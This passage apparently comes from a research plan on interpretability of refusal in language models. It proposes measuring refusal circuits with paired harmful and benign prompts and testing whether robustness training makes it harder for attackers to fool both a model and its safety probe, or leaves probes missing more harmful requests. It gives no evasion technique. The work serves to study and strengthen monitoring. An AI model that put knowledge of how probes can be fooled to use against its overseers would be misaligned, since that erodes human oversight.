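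Measuring circuit size requires pairs of prompts that differ in harmfulness but little else, such as a question about killing a process on a computer and one about killing a person. The score could be the log-probability of a whole refusal minus that of a whole helpful answer. The researchers would report faithfulness at every circuit size, so that the result doesn't depend on one threshold, and repeat the measurement on new prompts.

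If overlap causes both problems, the robust models should have smaller circuits at high faithfulness, and attackers should find it harder to fool the model and its probe at the same time. If making a model more robust instead makes it harder to monitor, the new probes should miss more harmful requests on the models that are hardest to break. The circuits could also shrink while the probes perform as before. Robust training would then help people explain refusal without making it easier to monitor.
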